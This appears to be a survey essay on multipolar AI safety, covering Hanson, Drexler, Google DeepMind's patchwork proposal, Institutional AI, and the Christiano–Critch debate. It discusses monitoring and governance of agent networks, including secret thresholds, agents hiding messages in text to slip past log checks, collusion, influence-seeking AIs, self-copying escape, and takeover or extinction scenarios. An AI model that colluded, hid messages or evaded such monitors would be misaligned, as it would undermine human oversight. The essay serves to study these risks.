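Hanson admitted that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn enough to live on. But people, unlike horses, can own part of a growing economy and live on that even if nobody needs their work. In *AI Risk Again* (Hanson, 2023), he suggests that the world economy could go from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every few months. If it doubled every six months, a 10,000-dollar investment that kept pace would be worth about 10 million dollars after five years. Humans could therefore own a shrinking share of the economy and still get much richer. This wouldn't help people who start with nothing or whose investments are taken from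 them.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* studies in detail a world with many artificial minds. An em is a software emulation of a human brain, and people can copy it or speed it up. Hanson assumed that ems arrive and that no single actor dominates, then used standard ideas from physics, economics and sociology to predict what would follow for topics including wages, war, cooling systems and swearing. For example, he expected competition to push wages down towards the cost of running an em, because ems are so easy to copy.

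The book predicts how such a society would work and says little about how to build safe minds. That omission matters little because an em would start with the values of the person whose brain it emulates. AI software doesn't start with a person's values, so a peaceful society of ems would be only weak evidence that law could control other kinds of AI.

### Who should work on control, and when

By 2017 Hanson thought AI risk had become something of an industry, and he argued that only two beliefs could justify this much concern from society. He started from how people control organisations. A large company is more powerful than any of its customers and in some ways smarter, but customers don't need to check how it manages its staff. Its owners do that because they lose money if they lose control of the company. If the company harms outsiders, they can sue it or stop dealing with it. Hanson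 expected AI developers to have the same incentives, so the public wouldn't need to pay for research on controlling their systems.

A local intelligence explosion would undermine this argument, because one small project could become stronger than everyone who might punish it. Hanson accepted that in that case safety might depend on the design of the first system. The other belief that could justify public concern is that people today should keep tight control over all future generations, including artificial ones. Every generation so far has slowly lost control of the world to its successors, and Hanson thought preventing this would be very hard and wasn't obviously worth doing.

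Hanson saw some use for alignment research. He thought developers should do most of it, once they had real systems to study, while a few people watched for earlier signs of trouble.

One weakness of liability law is that a developer can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for only a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to be careful. Hanson's 2023 Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, suggests extending liability law to cover such cases and perhaps requiring insurance. That would help with large accidents, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed most of the economy.

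Hanson's advice to wait also depended on his forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away. He gave this forecast in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, and said that building a research field so early would be like asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

Hanson connected the date to what he called lumpiness, or how much of the progress comes in a few big steps. Suppose AI is 200 years away on average. If it will arrive in one sudden step that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 0.5%, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it needs thousands of small steps and researchers have taken only some of them, the chance is far lower. Hanson pointed to the history of locomotives, where the biggest jumps in performance made up a small part of the total improvement. He found a similar pattern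 in academic citations, where the most cited papers receive a relatively small share of the total.

This makes it hard to tell how much of Hanson's advice came from expecting many AIs, because someone could expect many AIs and still expect them within ten years. Readers of the 2017 argument raised this point and mentioned Christiano, who didn't think foom was very likely but still considered alignment urgent. He had guessed a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20. Hanson called such numbers extreme and said he would happily bet against them. One reader added that saving money now wouldn't produce more talented researchers later, and that some of the philosophical problems might take a century to solve. Hanson doubted that solving them would be much use.

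Hanson's dates now look much too late. In 2019 he thought that AI researchers' typical estimates of 40 or 50 years were too short. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that even AI experts had expected slower progress. This doesn't refute Hanson's claim that many organisations will share the progress. But he wanted to wait until there were concrete systems to study, and there are now plenty. By his own reasoning, developers should be putting a lot of effort into control, even if no single AI will ever dominate.

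In March 2023 Hanson still thought it was too early. *AI Risk Again* describes the "rents" that leaders of organisations already take at the expense of owners and customers. He thought AIs might take two or four times as much, and that this would still be tolerable. For instance, if managers now keep 5% of what they should pass on, AIs might keep 20%. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each would be a small part of the world. This assumes that the ventures fail separately, which they might not if they all used copies of one model.

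A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, a LessWrong discussion of a 2022 post, objected that Christiano and many others expected gradual progress and still feared AI coups. Hanson had answered Christiano in 2019 by saying that economic research on principals and agents doesn't find that smarter agents are harder to control. By Hanson's account, Christiano replied that he was worried about a redistribution of wealth, not an agency problem. The research Hanson cited also concerns human agents, who differ in intelligence far less than a person and a superintelligence would.

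### Would the law still protect people?

In his *Quillette* essay, Hanson asks why working adults don't kill all the retirees and take their property. He answers that people mainly fear punishment, and also fear that one successful grab would lead to others, in which they might be the victims. He expected the same fears to restrain AIs.

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, makes a similar argument using Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could change the law and take it, but other owners would then wonder whether they were next, and people would work and invest less. Assadi thinks AIs that seized human property would create the same uncertainty for themselves. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he told Daniel Filan that he believed AI property rights were the best approach but had removed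 that claim from his post because he hadn't argued for it.

The deterrent is weaker if everyone can see where the seizures will stop. The United States took land from Native Americans for generations without making white settlers feel that their own farms were at risk. AIs could draw an equally clear line around humans. Workers also have a reason to protect pensions, because most of them expect to grow old, but no AI expects to become human. Hanson's proposal to mix humans and AIs in the same institutions might make the line less clear. It would be harder to cancel the humans' shares in a company without alarming its AI shareholders. But humans would have to establish those institutions while they still had enough power to insist on them.

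*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why people might lose that power without any revolt. It argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that replace their workers can also spend some of the profits on changing laws and public opinion. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but they could be losing influence over the state as well. This argument doesn't depend on a foom or a single dominant AI, and it applies directly to Hanson's retirees. Krueger, who wrote *ARCHES* with Critch, is a co-author of the paper.

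In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson raises a related worry that AI could concentrate global power and undermine vital political institutions unless people strengthen their local foundations. Economists can evidently disagree about whether existing institutions would be adequate.

Hanson proposes insurance against AI suddenly taking most jobs, for people who own nothing except their ability to work. *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* defines an event, such as labour force participation falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. A seller splits a diversified fund into two claims, one that receives the whole fund if the event happens and another that receives it if the event doesn't. Workers buy the first claim and investors buy the second. If the fund is worth 100 dollars and workers pay 5 for their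 claim, investors pay 95 for theirs, so the seller takes no risk. But poor workers might not be able to afford enough insurance, and they would still need a court willing to enforce the contract.

Other researchers think the law has to change. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that existing law probably puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by disempowering or destroying the other. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and bring claims for harm, as companies can. An AI with savings and enforceable contracts would have something to lose in a conflict. Hanson also opposes enslaving AIs that might resent it, and he thinks freeing them would cost little because competition would keep their wages low. Expecting many AIs can therefore lead to a substantial research programme, although this one is about designing laws rather than AIs.

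Even if the law worked as Hanson hopes, it wouldn't preserve human values. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson expects artificial life to take over the Earth eventually, with rulers very unlike us. More recently, Hanson warned on the podcast The Trajectory that our civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the current world order. He mainly wants law to give people a comfortable life during such changes. Someone who cares a lot about those successors' values would have a reason to support alignment research even if they agreed with Hanson about everything else.

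### Two grants in 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy supported both Hanson's work on many AIs and Russell's work on assistance games. Its *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* describes a June grant for Hanson to study a multipolar scenario, in which AI develops through the steady accumulation of ordinary software. In August, it backed the launch of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

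| | Hanson | Russell's centre |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $277,435 over three years | $5,555,550 over five years |
| Average per year | About $92,000 | About $1.1 million |
| Purpose | Part of one professor's time, an assistant and small expenses | A new centre with several senior researchers |
| Main reasons given | A thoughtful scholar with a plan ready, who probably wouldn't do the work otherwise | Building a research field, and Russell's focus on AI risk and good reputation |

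Hanson's total includes $12,910 that Open Philanthropy added in July 2017, when his university raised the cost of releasing him from teaching. He had requested $264,525 in the budget in George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, so Open Philanthropy gave him the full amount.

Russell's centre received twenty times as much money, but this isn't good evidence that Open Philanthropy preferred research on one human and one AI. A centre costs far more than a single scholar, and Open Philanthropy didn't mention takeoff or the number of AIs in its reasons for funding the centre. The centre's possible topics included "tradeoffs among humans", and two of the researchers involved, Michael Wellman and Joseph Halpern, were known for work on systems with several agents.

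Open Philanthropy said that Hanson's scenario wasn't necessarily the most likely one, and its main concern was that advanced AI might be very different from other software. It funded the research anyway because it wanted careful analysis of many scenarios. The grant shows that at least one major funder of AI safety would support work on a world with many AIs. We would need a comparable proposal from someone with Russell's standing to know whether Open Philanthropy would have paid millions for a whole centre on the subject.

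Hanson had first written his proposal for the Future of Life Institute in 2015. He planned to spend one year collecting models of what software costs and how productive programmers are, a second applying them to AI, and a third publishing the results. He wanted to predict the social consequences of AI, and his plan included no work on aligning one system or many.

Open Philanthropy hoped the project would lead to a book, but its grant page records no outcome, and Hanson doesn't seem to have published a book on this scenario. CSPI's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* lists two of his blog posts from the last months of the grant period, *How Lumpy AI Services?* and the reply to Christiano. Both cover closely related subjects, though he may have written them without the grant.

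## Superhuman ability spread over many systems, from Drexler to Google DeepMind

Hanson doubted that one AI would outgrow the rest of the world. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubted that a superintelligence had to be a single agent with its own goals. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that superhuman ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task.

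Drexler is a useful test case because he belonged to the same circle as people who expected a dominant AI. He wrote the report between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford published it. He also agreed that AI might improve extremely fast, so disagreement about takeoff speed can't explain any difference between his research priorities and theirs.

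### Services in place of an agent

A service delivers a limited result with a limited amount of time and computing power. One of Drexler's main examples is translation. A superb translation system would need to know a lot about chemistry, history and human psychology, but it takes in one text, produces another, and is then finished. It would gain nothing by acquiring more computers or stopping people from switching it off. Drexler expected that optimising it harder for quality and efficiency would leave it even less computation to spare for anything else.

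Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that rewrites itself. Drexler pointed out that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms and chips or building benchmarks. If AI can eventually do every human task, it can do each of these, and progress on one speeds up the others. This could produce an intelligence explosion in which no system modifies itself. For example, some systems would build a better translator, developers would test it, and users would get a version that doesn't change as they use it.

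Drexler thought people overlooked this possibility because humans learn and act with the same brain. Self-driving cars can separate the two. A million cars can send their experience to one development centre, which trains an improved driving system and sends it back to all of them, so no car has to learn by itself.

One of the services would develop new services. If a hospital wanted something that no existing service could do, it could order a new one. The whole collection could then do any task, even if no single service could do them all. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

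His model leaves open how many companies own the services. He thought automated research was compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, so one company might own all the services and dominate the world without building a unified agent.

### What researchers would study instead

Drexler's model removes or eases some of the problems that researchers associated with a single agent, and it creates others.

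| Problem | In a world of services |
|---|---|
| Putting all human goals into one AI's objective | Unnecessary, as each service needs only the standards for its own task |
| Keeping an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself | Avoided, as developers release fixed versions |
| Defining a task with clear limits | Becomes central |
| Predicting what people would approve of | Becomes a service that other systems can consult |
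| Preventing collusion | Arises because systems check one another's work |
| Finding combinations that behave like a dangerous agent | Arises because services can interact in unexpected ways |
| Controlling a self-directed agent | Remains, as someone may build one anyway |

Drexler still thought research on single agents could help developers set limits on tasks and recognise when a combination of services was becoming dangerous. He thought people would probably build self-directed agents unless something actively prevented them, and that advanced services would make this easier. He hoped to use the same services to prepare defences first. He expected agents to come later partly because they seemed to require conceptual breakthroughs, but a service that automates AI research might supply those breakthroughs.

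Drexler expected many systems, but he did not put conflicts between people at the centre of his research. His thirteen topics for further work on structured AI systems include unexpected behaviour in groups of services and people's incentives to break safety guidelines, but not how services should act when their users want incompatible things. He did say elsewhere that a model of human approval would have to allow for people's different preferences. In Critch and Krueger's terms, he moved from single/single towards single/multi.

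### Would the services stay separate?

In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's (2019) main objection was that individual services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide was writing the post itself. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He couldn't see how to split that work between one service that understood the ideas and another that wrote the post. He also noted that systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems whose parts people had designed separately.

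Drexler answered that a unified agent would need all the same abilities and a way to coordinate them, so combining them in one system only hides the complexity. Language models have weakened this answer. One general model can now translate a letter, write a program and analyse a contract, and developers adapt it to each role with instructions or a little extra training. Drexler has accepted that this counts against his argument, though he doesn't think it is decisive.

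Users may also prefer an agent. Drexler expected competition to push people into handing over quick tactical decisions, but he thought they would keep strategic ones, where they have time to compare advice and more to lose. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on her AI's advice. The company has no reason to keep her, so its services end up under one system that aims to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. That is a large concession, because an owner might want such an agent for profit even if services could provide everything it offered society.

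Ngo also worried about the overseer, which would have to combine services for each new task. A system trained to do this would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans, so it might become the kind of agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

Drexler denied that a group of rational agents must behave like one agent. AI services can compete to offer proposals and can criticise each other's proposals. He thought collusion would be easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can observe each other's actions. Developers could make it much harder by using many different systems, giving each a single decision to make, and giving it little information about the others. In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he gives essentially the same answer and says that a well-designed structure can be trustworthy even if its components aren't. This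 is a good argument that people could build services that don't combine into an agent, but a weaker argument that they will, since the structure costs money and a competitor could leave it out.

Ngo also argued, with less confidence, that researchers should concentrate on unified agents even if services arrive first. For illustration, reducing a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while reducing a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes 4.5. For this reason, someone could accept much of Drexler's forecast and still keep the older research agenda.

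### General ability from a patchwork of agents

In December 2025, five researchers at Google DeepMind based a safety proposal on a similar forecast. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. They argue that it may first appear as a patchwork of less general agents. They cite Drexler's model as a precedent.

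They say that most current alignment methods were developed with a single powerful system in mind. Their examples include training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it to follow written principles, and monitoring its written reasoning. These methods apply to one model at a time, but this doesn't show that their inventors expected one dominant AI. Several rival companies train their models on human ratings, and each would have reason to do so however many rivals it had.

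To show how a patchwork could work, Tomašev and colleagues describe four agents producing a financial report. Agent A assigns the tasks. B searches for market news and company filings, C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and D analyses the trends by running code. A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

The agents in this example differ mostly in their tools. Many current models can search, read documents and run code, and if A could do all three, it might not need the others. A better example would have agents whose abilities are hard to combine in one system.

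Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect specialised agents. The most advanced general models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. For example, a general model might cost 1 dollar per task and never fail, while a specialist costs 5 cents and fails 2% of the time. If each failure costs 10 dollars, the specialist is cheaper, at an average of 25 cents per task. That average rises to 2.05 dollars if each failure costs 100 dollars, which makes the general model cheaper.

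This is a convincing reason to expect many specialised agents, but it doesn't show that general ability will appear among them first. A company could build a fully general model that was too expensive for routine work, and customers could keep using specialists for most tasks. For the forecast to hold, something must also prevent developers from putting all the abilities into one model before a network has them.

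If a patchwork AGI appeared, people might not notice. A better managing agent could suddenly make an existing network much more capable, and no developer would have a new model to test.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, in the hope that they will fail for different reasons.

The first is the design of the market in which agents trade. Suppose many agents share a database, and one fills it with near-copies of existing entries. Searches become less accurate and more expensive for everyone. To make the agent pay for this harm, the market could compare each new entry with the existing ones and charge a high fee if it was 95% redundant, but very little if it added something new and verifiable. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful, so the fee would have to depend on the setting.

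The second layer is the safety of each agent. For example, an authorised overseer must be able to stop an agent safely. If that agent has delegated parts of its job to other agents, they may keep working after it stops, so the market also has to track what each agent delegates.

Tomašev and colleagues place the alignment of individual agents in this second layer and say that every agent needs it. They would begin with the methods they associate with the single-system view, then adapt them for agents that deal with other, possibly untrustworthy agents. Their proposal therefore keeps the existing research agenda and adds a great deal around it.

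The third layer is monitoring. Software would map which agents communicate and look for a stable group that exchanges a lot of information and is rapidly getting better at solving problems. Such a group might be the core of an emerging AGI. The warning thresholds would be secret and change over time, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

The fourth layer is regulation, including compulsory insurance. Insurers would charge more to cover agents with dangerous roles or poor controls, and uninsured agents couldn't enter the market. Tomašev and colleagues, like Hanson, look partly to law and liability, but they also want technical standards that let insurers and courts find out what an agent did.

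The market would be hard to isolate. Tomašev and colleagues want it separated from the open internet and real financial systems, with controlled connections to both. But the agents are valuable because they affect the real world, and every connection that lets them do so could also let them cause harm outside the market. Companies already allow agents to browse the web and use real accounts, so joining the market would mean giving up some of that freedom.

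Someone also has to run the market, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, could capture its central controls and use them as a weapon. An authority that could halt any agent in the world might come close to Bostrom's singleton.

### The same company's earlier approach

In April 2025, eight months before the patchwork paper, Google DeepMind published its approach to technical AGI safety, by Rohin Shah and colleagues. The paper names four areas of risk. In misuse, a person uses an AI to do harm. In misalignment, an AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, and in a mistake, it causes harm without realising it. Structural risks are harms that come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that could not have been prevented by changing just one of them.

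Shah and colleagues concentrated on misuse and misalignment. For misalignment, they proposed training a model well, and monitoring and restricting it in case the training failed. If pricing agents at several shops each served their owner faithfully but all learned to keep prices high, that would be a structural risk, which the proposed measures don't cover. Tomašev and colleagues treat such collusion as one of the main things a market for agents has to prevent.

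Shah knew about the alternative to a single agent, since Ngo mentions Shah's 2019 summary of Drexler's report. He also explicitly recognised risks from many AIs in his paper. He more likely left them aside because a technical plan for one developer naturally covers what that developer can do to its own models. This is evidence that people can expect a world with many AIs and still work mainly on one system at a time.

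### Larger teams and more general models

Events since 2025 partly support the patchwork hypothesis. Agents now work in large teams and can use shared standards to find tools and pass tasks to one another. In his recent essay, Drexler says that systems with many components now dominate and that coordinating them has become central.

But the members of a team are often copies of one general model with different instructions, as they were in Paliskara and colleagues' experiments. Single models have also improved faster than the patchwork argument suggested. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could handle software tasks only up to about three hours long, and that no single model came close to the full range of human abilities. As of December 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they are much more general.

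Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. A thousand copies of a model that finish in an hour what one copy would finish in six weeks don't meet that standard, because they are only faster. They would be better evidence for a patchwork if one copy couldn't finish the job however long it had.

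The evidence so far supports the expectation that agents will work in groups more strongly than the claim that general ability will first emerge from less general parts. Groups are worth studying whether or not that claim is true, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves call this research crucial even if AGI first arrives as a single system.

Tomašev and colleagues note that building a group of agents from copies of one model can reduce conflict within it, but Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that make collusion easier. Both can be right, because agents that agree readily may do so on bad plans as well as good ones.

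Copies of a model may also share blind spots. Suppose ten critics each catch 30% of deceptive proposals. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss about 3% of the proposals, but if they are copies that always miss the same ones, they will miss 70%. The alignment of the underlying model then matters more than that of any one model in a varied group, because one flaw can affect every copy.

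### Rules and penalties for groups of agents

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) build directly on the patchwork paper. They argue that agents that each pass a safety test alone can still drift into collusion when they interact repeatedly. They would keep training models on human ratings, but add rules and penalties that apply while the agents work.

The core of this system is a "governance graph", which records each agent's standing, such as warned, fined or suspended, and how that standing can change. A public, machine-readable rulebook lists what is forbidden. One part of the software checks logs of the agents' actions and messages for violations, and another applies the penalties. The same rules can govern agents built on different models.

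If agent i would receive u_i(a) from a set of actions a, and the penalty for its part in them is S_i(a), its new payoff is

u_i(a) − S_i(a)

Pierucci and colleagues show that no agent has a reason to break the rules on its own if the penalty is larger than anything it could gain by doing so. For example, an agent that would gain 30 by breaking a rule loses 10 overall if the penalty is 40.

This result assumes that violations lead to penalties. If the software catches only a quarter of violations, the penalty in the example has to exceed 120. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents can hide messages inside ordinary text. Their software relies on public logs, so it might miss the agents that collude most carefully.

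They also say that the right incentives would make an agent comply regardless of its internal preferences. This goes too far, because a fine deters an agent only if the agent cares about what it loses. An agent trying to copy itself to another computer might not care about money or reputation. Suspending its access could still stop it, but that would limit what it can do rather than change what it wants to do.

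Another difficulty is deciding what the rules are for. Pierucci and colleagues define the best outcome for society as the one with the highest total payoff for the players. Suppose two selling agents earn 10 each when they compete and 15 each when they fix prices, which costs their customers 20. If only the sellers count as players, price-fixing is better, because it raises the total from 20 to 30. If the customers' loss counts too, price-fixing yields only 10. Whoever writes the rules can ban price-fixing, but they first have to decide that the customers count.

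## Christiano and Critch on whether one AI and one person should come first

Paul Christiano is the hardest case for the idea that expecting a single dominant AI produced the one-human, one-AI framing. He expected a gradual takeoff with many powerful AIs, yet he defined alignment as a relationship between one AI and its operator. Andrew Critch also expected many AIs, but he thought companies would largely solve the problem of aligning one AI with its operator for their own reasons. He saw more danger in how AIs and institutions would affect one another. Both men took doctorates at Berkeley and had worked with Yudkowsky's institute, so a difference in training doesn't easily explain their disagreement.

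### Christiano's gradual takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI would probably transform the world over years instead of in one leap. He expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before it doubled within any one-year period, a test he repeats in *Arguments about fast takeoff*. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently, so even this "slow" takeoff would be a drastic change.

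Christiano's main argument is that it's usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore probably build a slightly worse version of a superintelligence first, which would already speed up growth and strengthen armies almost as much. Likewise, before any AI is excellent at improving AI, others will be mediocre at it, and their owners will already be using them.

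Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees. He argued that natural selection wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a fairly small change could produce a huge jump in that ability. AI developers are trying to build useful systems at every stage, so they are less likely to leave such a large improvement undiscovered.

If Christiano was right, the first AI capable of overpowering today's world would arrive when many organisations already had AIs nearly as strong. But he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

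### One assistant and one operator

Later in 2018, in *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, Christiano called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when she would prefer oranges. Christiano would still call it aligned, because it was trying to do what she wanted. His definition covers an AI's motives but not its knowledge or skill. It also doesn't cover what should happen when two operators want different things.

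It makes sense to separate motives from skill because greater capability should lead a well-meaning assistant to make fewer mistakes, but it makes an assistant with the wrong motives more dangerous. A well-meaning assistant can also ask questions, such as which fruit a person wants.

Christiano gave an argument for this work in a reply to Critch. AIs may end up trying to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Developers who can better control what their AIs try to do are less likely to cause this. The argument doesn't depend on the number of AIs, since a thousand developers would each need the same ability.

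The catastrophe he described also involves many AIs. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he wrote that the usual image of one malicious AI quickly defeating humanity was probably wrong. He thought people might instead use AI to pursue whatever is easy to measure. Police forces would get fewer reported crimes without preventing more crime, and investors would get wealth on paper without real control over resources. Society could gradually lose its ability to pursue other goals.

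Christiano also feared that training would produce some AIs that seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well as long as this gained them influence. A war or cyberattack might then cause a few systems to malfunction, their failure would disrupt others, and so many might fail together that people couldn't regain control.

Christiano's argument doesn't require a sudden takeoff or a single winner, though the chance of a fast takeoff may have made the work seem more urgent to him. He forecast many AIs, but in his forecast the trouble begins with AIs that aren't really trying to do what their operators want, so he still focused on one AI and its operator.

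### Critch and Krueger's case for preparing early

Critch and Krueger argued in 2020 that the two-party problem would soon involve more people and more AIs. Once a team can make one powerful AI do what the team wants, others will demand a share of control. The team can also make money by selling copies, and its competitors will try to build their own. They call this the multiplicity thesis.

They worried about "prepotent" AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humans have and which humanity couldn't stop even by acting together. A collection of AIs could be prepotent even if no single one was superintelligent. Two groups might also create a dangerous system that neither would have built alone, for example if one released an AI that lacked a crucial ability and the other published an algorithm that the AI found and used to acquire it.

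A network of automated companies that mined its own materials and built its own machines could also become prepotent. People would have nothing it needed, so they couldn't influence it through trade. Its waste or resource use could then kill them, because humans can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, while machines can work in many others.

Critch and Krueger didn't predict that people would fail to manage this. They cited the Montreal Protocol as a hopeful example, because governments agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their cautionary example was the First World War, when military leaders had machine guns and mustard gas but hadn't worked out how these weapons changed war. They concluded that researchers should think about the many-AI problem in technical detail before the world needs the answers.

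Even so, their report gives the most space to the simplest case:

| Who delegates to whom | Research directions |
|---|---|
| One person to one AI | 12 |
| One person to several AIs | 8 |
| Several people to one AI | 5 |
| Several people to several AIs | 4 |

Critch and Krueger expected discoveries about one person and one AI to help with the harder cases, so they did not disagree with Christiano about where a researcher might start learning. Critch disagreed with him about how much further work on the simple case would reduce the risk of extinction.

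### What companies will pay for

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch rated how much various research fields would help. He gave 1 out of 10 to both preference learning, which teaches AIs what people want, and research on keeping AIs reliable in unfamiliar situations. Companies already had strong reasons to fund both, since few customers want an assistant that ignores them or breaks down.

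Although multi-agent reinforcement learning involves several AIs, which learn by interacting with one another, Critch gave it only 2 out of 10. He thought it might mainly help companies deploy fleets of machines, which could learn to cooperate in ways that exclude people. He was much keener on computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into a decision.

On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Critch said that extinction was most likely to come from externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. If a company and its customer both gain from a deal that slightly damages everyone else, neither has much reason to pay for research that would prevent the damage.

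Critch also doubted that reliability research makes released products much safer. Suppose a company releases an AI as soon as it is 99% reliable. Research that gets it there a year earlier brings the release forward by a year, but the product is still 99% reliable. Christiano thought a company would also consider other qualities, such as speed. If it releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, a breakthrough in reliability might lead it to release with 8 for reliability and 2 for speed, instead of 5 for each.

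Critch replied that, in practice, reliability matters most in such decisions. This probably varies by product. An aircraft maker has to meet a fixed standard, but a chatbot company can sell a fast, cheap model that makes more mistakes.

### The production web

Critch's 2020 post had no concrete story of how humanity might die out, so he wrote several for *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). One begins with companies selling software that recommends business decisions. Managers discover it can do almost all their work, including settling conflicts among their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies automate.

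The most automated companies can negotiate fastest, and those in materials, construction and utilities start to trade heavily with one another. New factories use robots to build almost anything these companies order. One company develops software that can do engineering work, such as improving the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Critch calls this self-sufficient network the production web.

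At first people benefit greatly. Goods are so cheap that nobody can easily sue the companies for harming consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep expanding and gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need but machines don't.

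Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich. The stricter countries then relax their rules or decline. People die out in every version, through what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps.

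His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone who gets distracted catches up, and the group gets there no matter who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may even be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than the choices of particular firms.

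In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because if one company stopped, a rival would take over its business. Critch thought that giving every AI a strong preference for human survival would help, but that people would probably also have to reduce the competitive pressure. He worried that technical researchers who cared about extinction were leaving that task to social scientists.

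In another of his stories, two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked, and a fault in one country's warning system starts a war that kills everyone. It makes little difference whether software launches the weapons or an officer launches them on its advice.

### Two perfectly faithful AIs

An example with two people shows the core of Critch's argument. Suppose Nadia and Omar own competing companies, and each has an AI that perfectly serves its owner. Each AI can hold back a new product for more safety tests or race to release it. The table gives Nadia's payoff first, then Omar's.

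| | Omar's AI holds back | Omar's AI races |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's AI holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Nadia's AI races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for Nadia whatever Omar's AI does, so her faithful AI races. Omar's AI races for the same reason, and Nadia and Omar get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Making the AIs more faithful wouldn't help, because each is already doing the best it can for its owner.

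A binding agreement would help. If racing carried a penalty of more than 2, both AIs would hold back.

Repeated rounds could also give each AI a reason to hold back. Suppose each AI holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. Holding back is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. But if the winner of the first race can put the loser out of business, there may not be another round.

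### Would faithful AIs make the agreement themselves?

Christiano accepted that an aligned AI isn't automatically good at bargaining. But he couldn't see why a group of aligned AIs would silently continue towards an outcome that they and their owners all wanted to avoid. An AI running a company could explain the danger to its board and ask for help. AIs could also negotiate and draft an agreement. In the example, Nadia's AI would propose the penalty and Omar's would have good reason to accept.

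Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested that people could ask the first aligned AIs to design more cooperative ones. Carl Shulman expected governments to step in. The United States and its main allies produced over $40 trillion of the world's economic output of about $130 trillion, and China produced over $14 trillion. Shulman thought that if honest AI advisers told these governments that competition was about to kill everyone, they would be few enough to agree on a way to stop it.

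Critch answered that the tools for such agreements might not exist when people needed them. He imagined a company run by an AI that regularly checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage without them. The AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they have no good way to arrange it, and antitrust law may get in the way. Critch thought people would probably fail at this kind of bargaining without significant new research.

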